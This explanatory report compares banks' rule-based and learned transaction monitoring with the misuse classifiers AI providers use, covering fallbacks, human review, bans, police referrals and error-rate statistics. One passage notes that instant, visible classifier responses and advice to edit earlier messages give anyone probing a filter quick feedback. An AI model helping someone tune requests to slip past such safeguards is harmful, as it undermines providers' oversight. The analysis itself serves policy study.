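# Rule-based and learned transaction monitoring in banks as a precedent for flagging misuse of AI services

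## How banks and AI providers flag customers

Transaction monitoring is the automated screening of bank customers' transactions for signs of money laundering or other crime. Money laundering usually means passing criminal proceeds through ordinary channels until their origin is hard to trace. Banks use a broader definition that covers practically any dealing with the proceeds of crime, whatever the customer intended, as Jensen and Iosifidis (2023) explain in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, a review of the research. The international standards set by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, require banks to know who their customers are and how much risk each one carries, and to watch for suspicious behaviour and report it.

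Companies that sell access to AI models have built systems much like banks' transaction monitoring. A misuse classifier is an automated system that reads requests to an AI model, its answers or its internal activity and flags prohibited use. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, both run such classifiers and sometimes pass what they find to the police. The systems are similar because banks and AI providers both handle far more traffic than people can read, nearly all of it innocent, and need a machine to pick out the small part that deserves a closer look.

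### The law behind bank monitoring

The American rules are a convenient example because regulators publish them in detail. They start from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. According to FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), a chapter of a US bank regulator's examination manual, the act requires banks to keep records good enough to reconstruct what went on in an account and to send reports to the government. The simplest reports follow a fixed rule. A bank must file one for every cash transaction above $10,000, and if it knows that several smaller transactions on the same day belong to the same person, it must add them up.

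A bank must use judgement in deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to the authorities about a customer or transaction. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual that US bank regulators share, sets out when a bank must file one. The main trigger is activity totalling $5,000 or more that the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect may involve money laundering or another crime, is meant to get around the Bank Secrecy Act, has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer.

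Nobody enforced the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied, according to Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply and customers became more evasive, for instance by structuring, which means splitting a sum into smaller transactions so that none reaches a reporting threshold. Congress extended the law several times afterwards, most broadly in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, counted 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, or 12,870 a day, as well as 20.5 million cash reports. Banks and other institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports the next year, according to *Where Dirty Money Stops*, a summary by the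 law firm OlarteMoure.

### From transaction to report

Before any money moves, banks use know-your-customer checks to verify who a customer is and establish what activity to expect from them. According to the FFIEC, US rules require banks to understand the purpose of the relationship well enough to build a risk profile, and to keep that profile up to date. Banks need the profile to judge later whether activity is unusual for that customer. For example, large cash withdrawals are normal for a business that cashes cheques, but large cash deposits are odd.

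Monitoring software then looks for unexpected activity. It can do this in roughly three ways, and their differences matter for nearly all the evidence on how well monitoring works.

A fixed rule is an if-then condition written by experts. FFIEC's examples include a rule that lists all cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and one that lists customers whose $3,000 cash transactions add up to $30,000 within 15 days. Large banks run many such rules at once, some for all customers and some for a narrower group. Anyone can read a fixed rule and see why it flagged a transaction or customer.

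A hand-crafted risk index is a score whose inputs and formula are chosen by people, not fitted to labelled outcomes. Jensen and Iosifidis describe one by Larik and Haider, who used an algorithm to sort a bank's clients into groups, then scored each incoming transaction by comparing its size and frequency with what was usual for the client's group. Although the algorithm derived the groups from data, Larik and Haider chose the scoring formula and therefore what counted as risky.

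A learned model has weights or a structure fitted to labelled examples, such as past alerts that bank officers either reported or dismissed. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, multiplies each feature of a case by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Its weights are calculated from the training data, whereas an expert writing an index might guess that foreign transfers deserve double weight.

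Jensen and Iosifidis frame the general problem as estimating the probability F(x) = P(y = 1 | x), where x is the features of a transaction and y is 1 if the bank should report it and 0 if not. A good system raises an alert whenever F(x) is at least some threshold ε. Lowering ε catches more transactions that should be reported but also gives staff more alerts to review. The same formula works for a whole account or client, which is often the more sensible level because a single transfer rarely reveals much by itself.

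An alert is a flag that a monitoring system raises before anyone has judged whether it is justified. An inheritance or a house sale can trigger one. The bank normally has 30 days to file a report, and FFIEC states that this period starts once a review has given the bank reason to suspect something, not when the software highlights a transaction. Investigators look at the account and at what the bank knows about the customer, write down their conclusions and usually pass the case to a person or committee for a final decision. The bank does not have to prove a crime, or even identify one with certainty, and the manual calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment".

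An alert ends in a dismissal or a report. If the bank files a report, it is not allowed to tell the customer. The bank decides separately whether to close the account, and a law enforcement agency may ask it to keep the account open. The bank generally hears little about whether its report was useful, according to Jensen and Iosifidis, so most of what it knows about its accuracy comes from its own officers' decisions.

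### From request to ban

AI providers have similar stages to these, but the stages carry different weight. Identity checks play a smaller part in what the companies publish, and Anthropic uses its fuller checks to grant access. Users with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply to its Cyber Verification Program if the safeguards on its Opus models repeatedly interfere with their work. OpenAI describes checks it makes after a ban, when it looks for the same person's other accounts and tries to stop new ones.

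AI providers rely mainly on classifiers to flag misuse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when its model Claude Fable 5 receives a request for a restricted task or produces harmful output. Staff write rules that separate restricted content from allowed content, develop training data from those rules, then train and test the classifier. In banking terms this is a learned model, but its labels come from an unusual source, since a bank can train on its officers' verdicts on real past cases, whereas Anthropic describes starting from a written policy. Providers also still use fixed rules. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files, alongside classifiers and reasoning models.

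According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks run on every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. They cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger one. The provider usually responds with a fallback, sending the flagged request to a less capable AI model instead of the one the user chose. Anthropic currently sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and those involving offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8, and it notifies the user of the switch. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

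Anthropic deliberately sets these classifiers to fire too often. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, reasoning that missing a weapons request could be catastrophic, while a needless downgrade would only annoy the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, although the same question soon went through normally.

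Human reviewers get involved later, and mostly review accounts rather than single requests. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems first flag a conversation or an account. Trained reviewers then read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time, because a message that looks harmless alone may be part of a worrying pattern. They dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user, who can appeal. A small number of cases are investigated further, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Anthropic's steps include warning, suspension and termination. It counted 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025.

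On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next day that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026) reports in *'You are never truly anonymous'* that, according to investigators, Anthropic's monitoring picked up the messages, their severity sent them to a human review team, and the team contacted the police. Deputies arrested her at home. Outsiders can't easily tell exactly what qualifies a conversation for such a referral, and Brinsa (2026) complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company publishes no threshold.

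AI classifiers differ from bank monitoring in speed and disclosure. A bank's alert opens a review that can take weeks, and the customer must not learn of any report that results. An AI classifier acts at once, and the user usually learns that it has. Anthropic also notes on its help page that editing the earlier message before retrying often helps. This openness is considerate towards a biology student with an innocent question, but it also gives anyone probing the filter an immediate result.

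The other difference is that US law requires banks to report suspicious activity but mostly leaves AI providers to decide whether to report. De Mello Barreto (2025) notes in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that American law lets providers disclose messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but does not clearly require them to. Merken and Scarcella (2026) found in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that there is also no broad federal duty to make public the dangerous behaviour of the models themselves. A bill in the House of Representatives would change part of this by requiring developers of frontier AI to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

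### Why the published error figures do not compare

Jensen and Iosifidis write that over 98% of all bank alerts can be false positives. AI providers tend to quote a different kind of figure. When Fable 5 came out, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that one group of restrictions would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. The first figure is a percentage of alerts and the second is a percentage of all traffic, so comparing them doesn't show whether banks or AI companies flag customers more accurately.

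Three quantities need separating:

- Recall is the fraction of truly bad cases that the system flags.
- The false positive share of alerts is the fraction of alerts that prove unjustified.
- The false positive rate, as statisticians call it, is the fraction of all harmless traffic that the system flags.

The bank figure is the share of alerts that are false positives. A provider's "share of traffic" is the number of flags divided by all requests, which is very close to the false positive rate when bad requests are rare and most flags are mistaken.

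If 10 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a number assumed here for illustration, a classifier that flags 0.05% of traffic raises 500 flags. Even if it catches all 10 harmful requests, the other 490 flags, or 98%, are false. Yet it flags only about 0.049% of harmless requests. So "98% false positives" and "0.05% of traffic" can both describe the same system.

The general relation is short. Write p for the share of requests that are harmful, r for recall and q for the share of all traffic that the system flags. Then

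false positive share of alerts = 1 − (r × p / q).

With p = 0.00001, r = 1 and q = 0.0005, this gives 0.98 again. Varying the assumptions while keeping the 500 flags fixed shows how much depends on the part nobody can see:

| Harmful requests (assumed) | Caught | Recall | False flags | False positive share of alerts | Harmless traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 490 | 98% | 0.049% |
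| 10 | 5 | 50% | 495 | 99% | 0.050% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 400 | 80% | 0.040% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 490 | 98% | 0.049% |

The classifiers in the first and last rows have identical false positive figures when rounded as shown, even though one catches every harmful request and the other misses nine in ten. Recall can't be calculated from either the bank's kind of number or the provider's, and measuring it directly would require knowing about the cases the classifier missed.

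The comparison would be rough even if the denominators matched. A bank may count alerts on whole accounts or clients, whereas a provider's traffic figure counts requests, and one user can send hundreds of them. The meaning of "false" also differs. At a bank, it usually means that the case did not merit a report, which does not prove that no laundering took place. An officer at a bank would have to review 490 false alerts as 490 cases, whereas at an AI provider the same number may only mean that a somewhat weaker model answers 490 requests, with no employee involved. This is one reason a provider can set its threshold so low.

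### Who has proposed banks as a model

People who cite banking as a precedent for AI have focused mostly on the legal duties to identify customers, keep records, monitor and report, and much less on how alerts are generated. They also want these duties for different purposes.

Egan and Heim proposed that compute providers, the companies that rent out the computing power on which developers train AI models, run know-your-customer checks. They wanted to close a gap in US export controls, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China but still let Chinese entities rent the same chips through the cloud. A provider would check any customer whose project exceeds a computation threshold, initially set at around the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. It would verify the company, its directors and the people who really own or control it, ask what the computation is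 for, and report customers who fit a government-defined high-risk profile. It would not need to read the customer's data. Egan and Heim expected developers to evade the checks by dividing a large project into pieces below the threshold, as bank customers do when they split transactions to avoid reporting (structuring). They also acknowledged that the banking checks are expensive, citing an estimate that US financial crime compliance cost $40.7 billion in 2022. Their proposal covers the building of models, not their everyday use.

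BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, distinguishes this idea from a second one, in which AI companies check the users of models with dangerous capabilities. Wheeler (2026), who runs a crime-analysis consultancy, argues for something like the second in *Regulating tech companies like banks*. He reasons that nobody knows how to write a rule for safe training, but that a rule requiring companies to monitor use, ban offenders and report them can be written. He would require identity checks for large-scale customers, "suspicious usage reports" to a central agency, and examiners who test whether the monitoring works. These examinations may be the most distinctive part of the bank model. Regulators fine a bank for running an inadequate programme, rather than for letting one launderer through. FinCEN penalised TD Bank $1.3 billion on this basis in 2024. Wheeler concedes that no one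 monitors a model running on a user's own machine, and that banks file defensive reports that nobody reads.

In the most careful treatment of the legal side, de Mello Barreto considers two American precedents for catching catastrophic misuse of AI, such as help with biological weapons. One is the law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online services to report what they find but not to search for it. He worries that a company under such a rule might prefer not to look. The other, the Bank Secrecy Act, avoids this problem by requiring institutions to keep records. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974. In his reading, it survived because the government needed legal process to get the records, the requirements covered particular kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement.

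He doubts that the argument fully applies to AI conversations, which can expose intimate thoughts and personal relationships in a way that bank records do not. Since *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 ruling on mobile phone location data, American courts have paid more attention to how revealing a digital record is, so they might reject blanket monitoring of chats even though they would allow it for bank records. The Florida case gives his point some support, because the arrested woman said she used AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff. De Mello Barreto suggests safeguards that go beyond the Bank Secrecy Act. Automated systems would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic risk. Providers could not hand over unflagged conversations in bulk, and they would delete collected data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved it. Police could not use the material for lesser offences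 they happened to come across.

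## Fixed rules and hand-crafted risk indices in published studies

De Mello Barreto wants AI providers to scan only for predefined signs of danger, which is how most bank monitoring already works. In banking, experts often choose these signs without knowing which past customers had laundered money, and readers of the published studies can rarely tell whether the experts chose well.

### How a bank builds and tunes its rules

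A fixed rule checks one or more attributes of a transaction. Rouhollahi (2021), in *Towards Artificial Intelligence Enabled Financial Crime Detection*, lists the usual attributes, including amount, type, time, frequency, origin, destination, and accompanying text. An expert can write a rule on a single attribute, such as flagging any payment to a country that the Financial Action Task Force has blacklisted, or combine several, such as flagging repeated transfers to the same account. Other rules compare a customer's transactions with their earlier ones. For example, a bank might calculate a customer's average payment and flag any payment more than 300% above it, which means anything over $4,000 if the average is $1,000.

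Experts also write rules to catch people who try to evade other rules. *Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (2018) gives the example of a US bank where an outside company flags transactions above $10,000, near misses such as $9,999, and series such as five transactions of $2,000 within 24 hours. An analyst then decides which flags to pass to the bank's headquarters.

The thresholds in a rule can come from the law or from the bank's own data. *JevRisk* (2026), a study of automated risk assessment, uses both methods and lists all its thresholds. Its structuring flag counts cash deposits of at least $9,000 but below $10,000, because banks must report cash from $10,000 upwards. Most of its other thresholds are 95th percentiles among customers who used the channel at least once: 11 cash deposits, 9 different senders of electronic transfers and 7 different recipients. With percentiles,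 experts don't have to guess a number, but the share of customers who will look unusual is fixed in advance. About one in 20 of those who use the channel will reach the threshold, even if all of them are honest.

Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* describes who sets the rules and thresholds at German banks. German law requires banks to cover every money-laundering pattern that the national financial intelligence unit publishes. Teams at the banks turn these patterns into rules, fit them to the bank's business and risk appetite, and document how they chose each threshold. They usually review the whole system once a year, and they use two tests to decide whether to move a threshold.

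In a below-the-line test, the bank lowers the threshold and analysts read the extra alerts. If some of them warrant a suspicious activity report, the old threshold was too high. In an above-the-line test, the bank raises the threshold and checks whether it would lose any justified reports or only false positives.

Suppose a bank lowers a cash threshold from $10,000 to $8,000, gets 200 extra alerts and finds that 6 merit a report. The bank now knows that the old rule missed at least 6 cases and that catching them requires 194 needless reviews, but it still knows nothing about launderers who deposit $7,900 or never use cash. A below-the-line test therefore gives limited evidence about recall, and only for activity just under the threshold.

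Even with these results, the bank still has to decide whether 6 cases are worth 194 reviews. Deloitte calls the process "rather subjective and informal", mainly because nobody knows what a missed case costs. Some simple algebra shows how much this matters. Let a be the cost of a needless review, b the cost of a missed case and F(x) the probability that a case deserves a report. Flagging is the cheaper choice when F(x) × b is greater than (1 − F(x)) × a, so the best threshold is

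ε = a / (a + b).

If a review costs $50 and a missed case costs $5,000, the bank should flag any transaction with more than about a 1% probability of being illicit. If a missed case costs $50,000, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. The bank can calculate the cost of a review from its payroll, but it has to guess the cost of a missed case.

Rules also overlap. When two target the same kind of laundering, raising the threshold on one may do no harm while the other is in place, but a lot of harm if someone later relaxes the other too. Teams that test rules one at a time can miss this.

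### Scoring one customer with a rule and an index

A risk index requires more decisions than a fixed rule. Its designer chooses the inputs, converts them to a common scale, weights and adds them, and sets the total that triggers an alert.

If a café owner deposits $24,000 in cash over a month, her bank's rule for flagging monthly cash deposits totaling at least $25,000 won't raise an alert. It would if the limit were $20,000.

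Suppose a different bank scores her from 0 to 10 on how her cash deposits compare with those of other cafés, how quickly money leaves her account and how much of it goes abroad. She gets 8, 3 and 2, a total of 13, and this bank raises an alert at 5 or more.

| Ingredient | Score | Weight, version A | Points | Weight, version B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash compared with other cafés | 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
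| Speed at which money leaves | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Transfers abroad | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 5.3 (alert) | | 4.3 (no alert) |

The café owner behaved identically in both versions, but the designer of version B thought speed mattered more than cash. If the weight on foreign transfers stays at 0.2 and the weight on cash is w, the weight on speed is 0.8 − w. Her total is then 8w + 3(0.8 − w) + 0.4, or 5w + 2.8, which reaches 5 when w is 0.44. A designer who chose 0.45 would flag her and one who chose 0.43 would not, and without labelled cases neither could show that the other was wrong.

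Known outcomes would give them evidence to argue from. In a study that Jensen and Iosifidis describe, Deng and colleagues also added two features with weights of ω and 1 − ω, but they then used logistic regression to relate the sum to investigators' verdicts on 92 accounts. Their formula looks almost the same as the café owner's, but it can be tested against those verdicts.

Setting the alert threshold is also difficult without labelled cases. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes fixing the number of alerts allowed per 10,000 transactions, then picking the threshold that gives the highest recall within that limit. A bank with no labelled cases can keep alerts to a number its staff can handle, but it can't measure recall, so it can't tell what it is missing.

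### What Jensen and Iosifidis found in the research

Jensen, who worked at the Danish bank Spar Nord, and Iosifidis published their review in 2022 and revised it in 2023. They noticed that money laundering researchers were working on two different problems, and they gave each a name.

Client risk profiling assigns a client a general level of risk, such as low, medium or high. Suspicious behaviour flagging decides whether to raise an alert on a client, an account or a transaction. The two can overlap, since a bank could use the estimated probability that a client should be reported as that client's risk profile. But the published studies of the two problems look quite different.

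Researchers who study profiling mostly want to find and explain risk factors. Alexandre and Balsa, for example, sorted about 2.4 million clients of a financial institution into seven groups and designated two as risky. One group made many small transactions, and the other had older accounts and larger transactions. Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues fitted a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions about a client, to 181 clients of a Mexican institution and found that longer-standing clients were riskier. They did not set any clients aside to test the tree, so their result may not apply to clients beyond those 181. All the profiling studies in the review used private data, but most of the researchers shared a fair amount about the features they used.

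Researchers who study flagging share much less. Jensen and Iosifidis found many short papers that were only suggestive, and concluded that undisclosed features and hand-crafted risk indices are typical of this part of the literature. Zhang and Trubey had unusually good data, a US institution's real decisions on its own alerts, but disclosed none of the ten features their models used. Such gaps made it hard for Jensen and Iosifidis to compare the flagging studies or say which approach works best.

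### Three studies that used an index

Larik and Haider's *Clustering based anomalous transaction reporting* (2011) presents an index that compares the size and frequency of each transaction with what is usual for the client's group. Their data contained about 8.2 million transactions. According to Jensen and Iosifidis, they first compressed each client's features with principal component analysis, which replaces many features with a few combinations that keep as much of the variation as possible. They then grouped the clients with a modified version of K-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres among the clients, assigns each client to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its clients, and repeats the last two steps. Their version also limits how far a client can be from the centre of its group.

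The method deals sensibly with the café owner, whose cash would look odd among salaried employees but ordinary among other café owners. It could fail badly if a gang runs hundreds of accounts in the same way, because the algorithm may put them in a group of their own, where each would look normal. Larik and Haider had no labels, so they could not check how often such failures happened.

Raza and Haider (2011), in *Suspicious activity reporting using dynamic bayesian networks*, also considered the order of transactions. They grouped clients with fuzzy C-means, which lets a client belong partly to several groups. For each group they trained a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how likely each kind of transaction is given the ones before it. If clients in a group followed a cash deposit with a card payment 60% of the time and with a foreign transfer 1% of the time, a foreign transfer straight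 after a deposit would stand out, even if neither transaction would alone.

Raza and Haider looked at the amount, period and type of one or two earlier transactions and calculated their index from the network's probabilities. The probabilities came from data, but Raza and Haider devised the method for turning them into a risk score. They had no labels either. Jensen and Iosifidis presume that Raza and Haider used the same 8.2 million transactions as Larik and Haider. If so, the two studies applied untested methods to the same bank's records, and agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it looks.

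Rocha Salazar, Segovia Vargas and Camacho Miñano (2021) went further by measuring accuracy and comparing their method with a rule-based system. They worked with a large financial institution in Mexico. Experts first gave risk scores to the values of features such as age, nationality and transaction statistics. The researchers then tried four ways of grouping clients, preferred fuzzy C-means and picked out one high-risk group. They scored the transactions in that group with an index that weights features by their variance. In their system, clients first become suspicious by belonging to a particular group, whereas Larik and Haider's index flags clients who differ from their group.

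Setting weights by variance replaces an expert's choice of 0.5 or 0.3 with another judgement, though it sounds more objective. Variance measures how much customers differ from each other, which may have little to do with crime. If features that vary more get more weight, as they do in basic principal component analysis, rare warning signs get little. A yes-or-no feature that is true of half of all customers has a variance of 0.25, while one that is true of one customer in 1,000, such as a payment to a sanctioned country, has a variance of about 0.001, some 250 times smaller.

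Rocha Salazar and colleagues trained their system on 26,751 transactions by private customers and 3,527 by businesses, all from January 2020. (Jensen and Iosifidis give the business figure as 3,572, probably by swapping two digits.) They tested it on 1,000 private and 600 business transactions from February, and report a lower proportion of false positives and higher accuracy than the rule-based system. Testing on a later month was a good choice, since a bank also has to apply its system to new transactions.

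The sample is small for such a rare crime, though. Jensen and Iosifidis note good results on balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of innocent transactions that the system clears. The researchers drew their test transactions at random. If one transaction in 1,000 is suspicious, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one. A system that catches it and clears 95% of the rest has a balanced accuracy of 97.5%. If the system misses it, the figure drops to 47.5%. A larger share of suspicious transactions in the sample would make the result steadier, but "suspicious" would then have to mean something much broader than laundering. The study is still the best evidence of the three in favour of an index, but it covers only one institution over two months.

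### Indices and rules that rest on learned groups

All three indices are built on groups that an algorithm found in the data, so these systems are not purely hand-crafted.

Rules can also be based on groups of similar clients. *Um Sistema Multiagente no Combate ao Braqueamento de Capitais* (2018), a Portuguese-language study of software agents for detecting laundering, clusters clients into five profiles using a year of transactions, then sets limits for each profile. For the three risk profiles, the limits come from the highest monthly value in the data. For standard and low-use clients, the system compares a month's activity with a year's total. The rules are easy to read, but explaining why a limit was set at a particular level requires going back to the clustering. Taking limits from past maxima is also risky, because a launderer who was already active that year may have raised them.

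After forming their seven groups, Alexandre and Balsa used decision trees to find simple rules that reproduced them, presumably because bank officers find rules easier to work with. Stavrositu and co-authors combine expert rules with machine learning in a single weighted score. To judge any of these systems, readers need to know which parts have been checked against known outcomes. Larik and Haider did not check any part of their system this way, and neither did Raza and Haider.

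### What readers cannot conclude

If Larik and Haider's index had flagged one in 1,000 of the 8.2 million transactions, it would have produced 8,200 alerts. Random selection could produce just as many, so showing that the index does better requires knowing how many of the alerts were justified. Without labels, researchers can show that a system finds unusual behaviour, but not that the behaviour is criminal.

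Some researchers ask experts for an opinion instead. Camino and colleagues combined three methods of finding outliers, tested them on a million transactions from a company that makes anti-money-laundering software, and reported that the company's feedback was positive. That feedback has some value, but the company saw only what the system flagged, so it could not assess what the system missed.

In a test on bitcoin transactions, Lorenz and colleagues found that seven methods of detecting unusual transactions all did substantially worse than a model trained on labels, which they had for part of their data. Jensen and Iosifidis caution that bitcoin transactions may be too different from bank transactions for the result to carry over, and the labels came from a heuristic. Still, the result gives some reason not to assume that an index built without labels works just because its designer's reasoning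 sounds plausible.

When a study doesn't disclose its features, readers can't tell whether it got better results than another study because of a better method or better inputs, and they can't repeat it at another bank. They also can't check whether a feature reveals the outcome the model is meant to predict, as might happen if a model that predicts officers' verdicts used something officers record only after they have decided. And they can't object to features that seem unfair. The Mexican study lists nationality among its features, so readers can ask whether it belongs in a risk score.

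Researchers do have a reason to withhold details. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a study of whether launderers know their bank's thresholds, notes that many systems still rely on simple thresholds protected mainly by being supposedly confidential. *TRACK* (2026), which presents a method for detecting suspicious accounts, warns that publishing detection methods in detail may help people evade them. Profiling studies may be more open because learning that older accounts are riskier doesn't tell a launderer how to avoid an alert. But *JevRisk* shows that a flagging study can publish its thresholds, at least when they aren't a bank's live settings. Researchers could also name the features and withhold only the exact limits, which would answer many of a reader's questions without telling launderers what number to stay under.

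Public artificial data may make risk indices easier to compare, because anyone can run two of them on the same data and see which does better. Jensen and Iosifidis could find only one public data set in the field, the bitcoin one. Researchers have since released SynthAML, which contains more than 16 million artificial transactions and 20,000 alerts generated by a statistical model fitted to Spar Nord's confidential records. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) uses SynthAML as its main test.

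It is unclear how well the winner would do at a real bank. Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AMLgentex* that existing artificial data sets often overlook uncertain labels and launderers' strategic behaviour, and they built a generator that includes both. *AMLNet* (2025) compares its artificial transactions with the patterns that Australia's financial crime agency would lead one to expect. Unusual volumes appear in 84.9% of its suspicious transactions, against an expected range of 10% to 60%, so results on this data would probably overstate the performance of an index that gives a lot of weight to volume.

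### The case for rules

Many banks still rely on rules despite the limited evidence for them, partly because rules are easy to defend. Deloitte writes that outside reviewers may treat poor documentation of rules and thresholds as a failure to meet the standards, which can lead to fines. It also writes that German law requires the regulator to be able to understand how a monitoring system works. A bank can explain in one sentence why a rule flagged the café owner. With a hand-crafted index, it can show the formula but also has to explain why cash has a weight of 0.5.

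An auditor can easily check that a bank ran a rule properly by searching the records for every transaction that met the rule's condition and confirming that each one produced an alert. But a bank could pass this audit even if the rule fails to catch launderers, for example because its threshold is far too high.

Rules also work without labelled cases, which is probably their biggest practical advantage. If the authorities publish a new laundering pattern, a bank can write a rule for it before catching anyone using it. A learned model needs examples, and Deloitte points out that a bank usually knows only about the transactions it reported itself, which may include very few for any particular type of laundering. A model trained on a handful of cases may pick up details that have nothing to do with the crime.

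Rules miss whatever their writers didn't anticipate, and they produce the many false positives that banks complain about. Rouhollahi also argues that launderers soon find out about the rules and change their methods. She instead trained a model on 100,000 transactions, but she had to label them first, and banking experts could manage only 10% of them by hand. For the rest, she used simple rules to classify each transaction as suspicious or not, and took the majority result as the label. Any model trained on such labels learns largely to imitate the rules, so it is likely to miss suspicious transactions that most of the rules miss.

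## Tests of learned models on banks' past alerts

Rouhollahi had to produce most of her labels with rules, but a bank that has monitored its customers for years already has many better ones, because it has recorded whether an officer dismissed or reported the case behind each alert. Researchers have used such records to train models and to check whether a model would have served the bank better than its rules.

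In nearly all of these tests, the model scores old cases and the researchers compare its scores with what officers decided at the time. This is a cheap and safe way to try out a model, since no launderer goes free if it fails. But the researchers can only count the launderers the bank noticed.

### How a model learns from old alerts

Suppose a bank has 10,000 old alerts and its officers reported 300 of them. The bank turns each alert into a row of features, such as how much money the account received in the past week and from how many senders. It labels each row with the officer's decision. It then fits a model to the older alerts and keeps the most recent ones for testing, because in service the model will be used on alerts newer than any it was trained on.

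Researchers in this field often choose gradient-boosted trees. The method starts with one small decision tree, which gives a rough estimate of how risky each alert is. It then fits a second tree to the errors of the first, a third to the errors that remain, and so on. The final score is the sum of the outputs of all the trees, often hundreds.

The bank still has to choose a threshold for the model's score. Suppose officers reported 30 of 1,000 newer alerts. A threshold of 0.4 would select 200 alerts, including 27 of the 30, and a threshold of 0.7 would select 80, including 18. The lower threshold would find 9 more reportable cases but require 120 more reviews. The same model can appear to miss few reportable cases or many depending on the threshold, which makes many published comparisons hard to interpret.

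### Three older tests

Zhang and Trubey used 6,113 alerts from a US financial institution, which had reported only 34 of them to the authorities. A model that dismissed every alert would have been right 99.4% of the time but missed every reported case, so accuracy is almost no guide to a model's usefulness here. To keep their models from learning to dismiss everything, Zhang and Trubey left some of the dismissed alerts out of the training data or repeated some of the reported ones. According to Jensen and Iosifidis, both changes helped one of the six models tested, a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. A neural network did best, and the changes made little difference to it.

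Thirty-four cases are very few. If researchers set aside a third of them for testing, they have about 11 test cases, so catching one more or one fewer changes recall by about 9 percentage points. Because none of the ten features are disclosed, nobody else can repeat the test on more cases.

Jullum and colleagues (2020) had more to work with. They obtained four kinds of transaction from a Norwegian bank:

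| What the bank had done | Transactions | Treated in the main test as |
|---|---|---|
| Never flagged | 16,192 | Legal |
| Flagged, then dismissed after a brief look | 14,932 | Legal |
| Flagged, then dismissed after a thorough investigation | 1,260 | Legal |
| Flagged and reported | 750 | Illegal |

Jullum and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on the client's background, the client's behaviour and any earlier alerts. Unusually, they also included transactions the bank had never flagged, because a model trained only on alerts has no examples of ordinary customers. They found that adding these transactions improved performance.

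They also proposed a sensible way to compare a model with an existing system. They fix the recall, say at 90% of the reported transactions, and lower the model's threshold until it reaches that level. Then they measure the proportion of all transactions it has to flag. If one system needs to flag 20% of transactions and another 50%, the bank can use the first to catch the same share of reported transactions with two-fifths of the work.

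Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, built a model that ranks the alerts that rules have raised, so that a bank can drop the lowest ones or review the highest first. They did not try to replace the rules, which was realistic. Four years later, El Harras and Salahddine (2025), in *Tracking financial crime through code and law*, a review of compliance technology, repeated the judgement of Oztas and colleagues that replacing rules with machine learning is still more of an aspiration than a reality.

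The data came from an unnamed bank and covered about half a million flagged transfers between 400,000 accounts over roughly a year. Officers had found fewer than 3% of the flagged accounts suspicious. Eddin and colleagues trained their model on the first 60% of the period, used the next 10% to choose among 50 versions, and tested on the last 30%. Five of the seven researchers worked at Feedzai, a vendor of software for detecting financial crime.

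Their headline result is 80% fewer false positives with over 90% of the true ones kept. The 80% was a choice. They set the threshold so that one in five of the unjustified alerts would survive, and the finding is how many justified alerts survived with them. For the bank with 10,000 alerts and 300 reports, the result would look like this:

| | Before ranking | After ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Justified alerts | 300 | 270 |
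| Unjustified alerts | 9,700 | 1,940 |
| Total to review | 10,000 | 2,210 |
| False positive share of alerts | 97% | 88% |

Officers would have about a fifth of the work, though most of the alerts they read would still be innocent. Dropping alerts at random would have kept only 60 of the justified ones, so the model was clearly better than chance at identifying them. The bank would also miss 30 cases that its officers would have reported, and it would have to explain to a regulator why nobody looked at them. Eddin and colleagues say their method sacrifices no explainability because a rule still triggers every alert. That is true of the alerts the bank keeps, but the model's score determines which alerts it drops.

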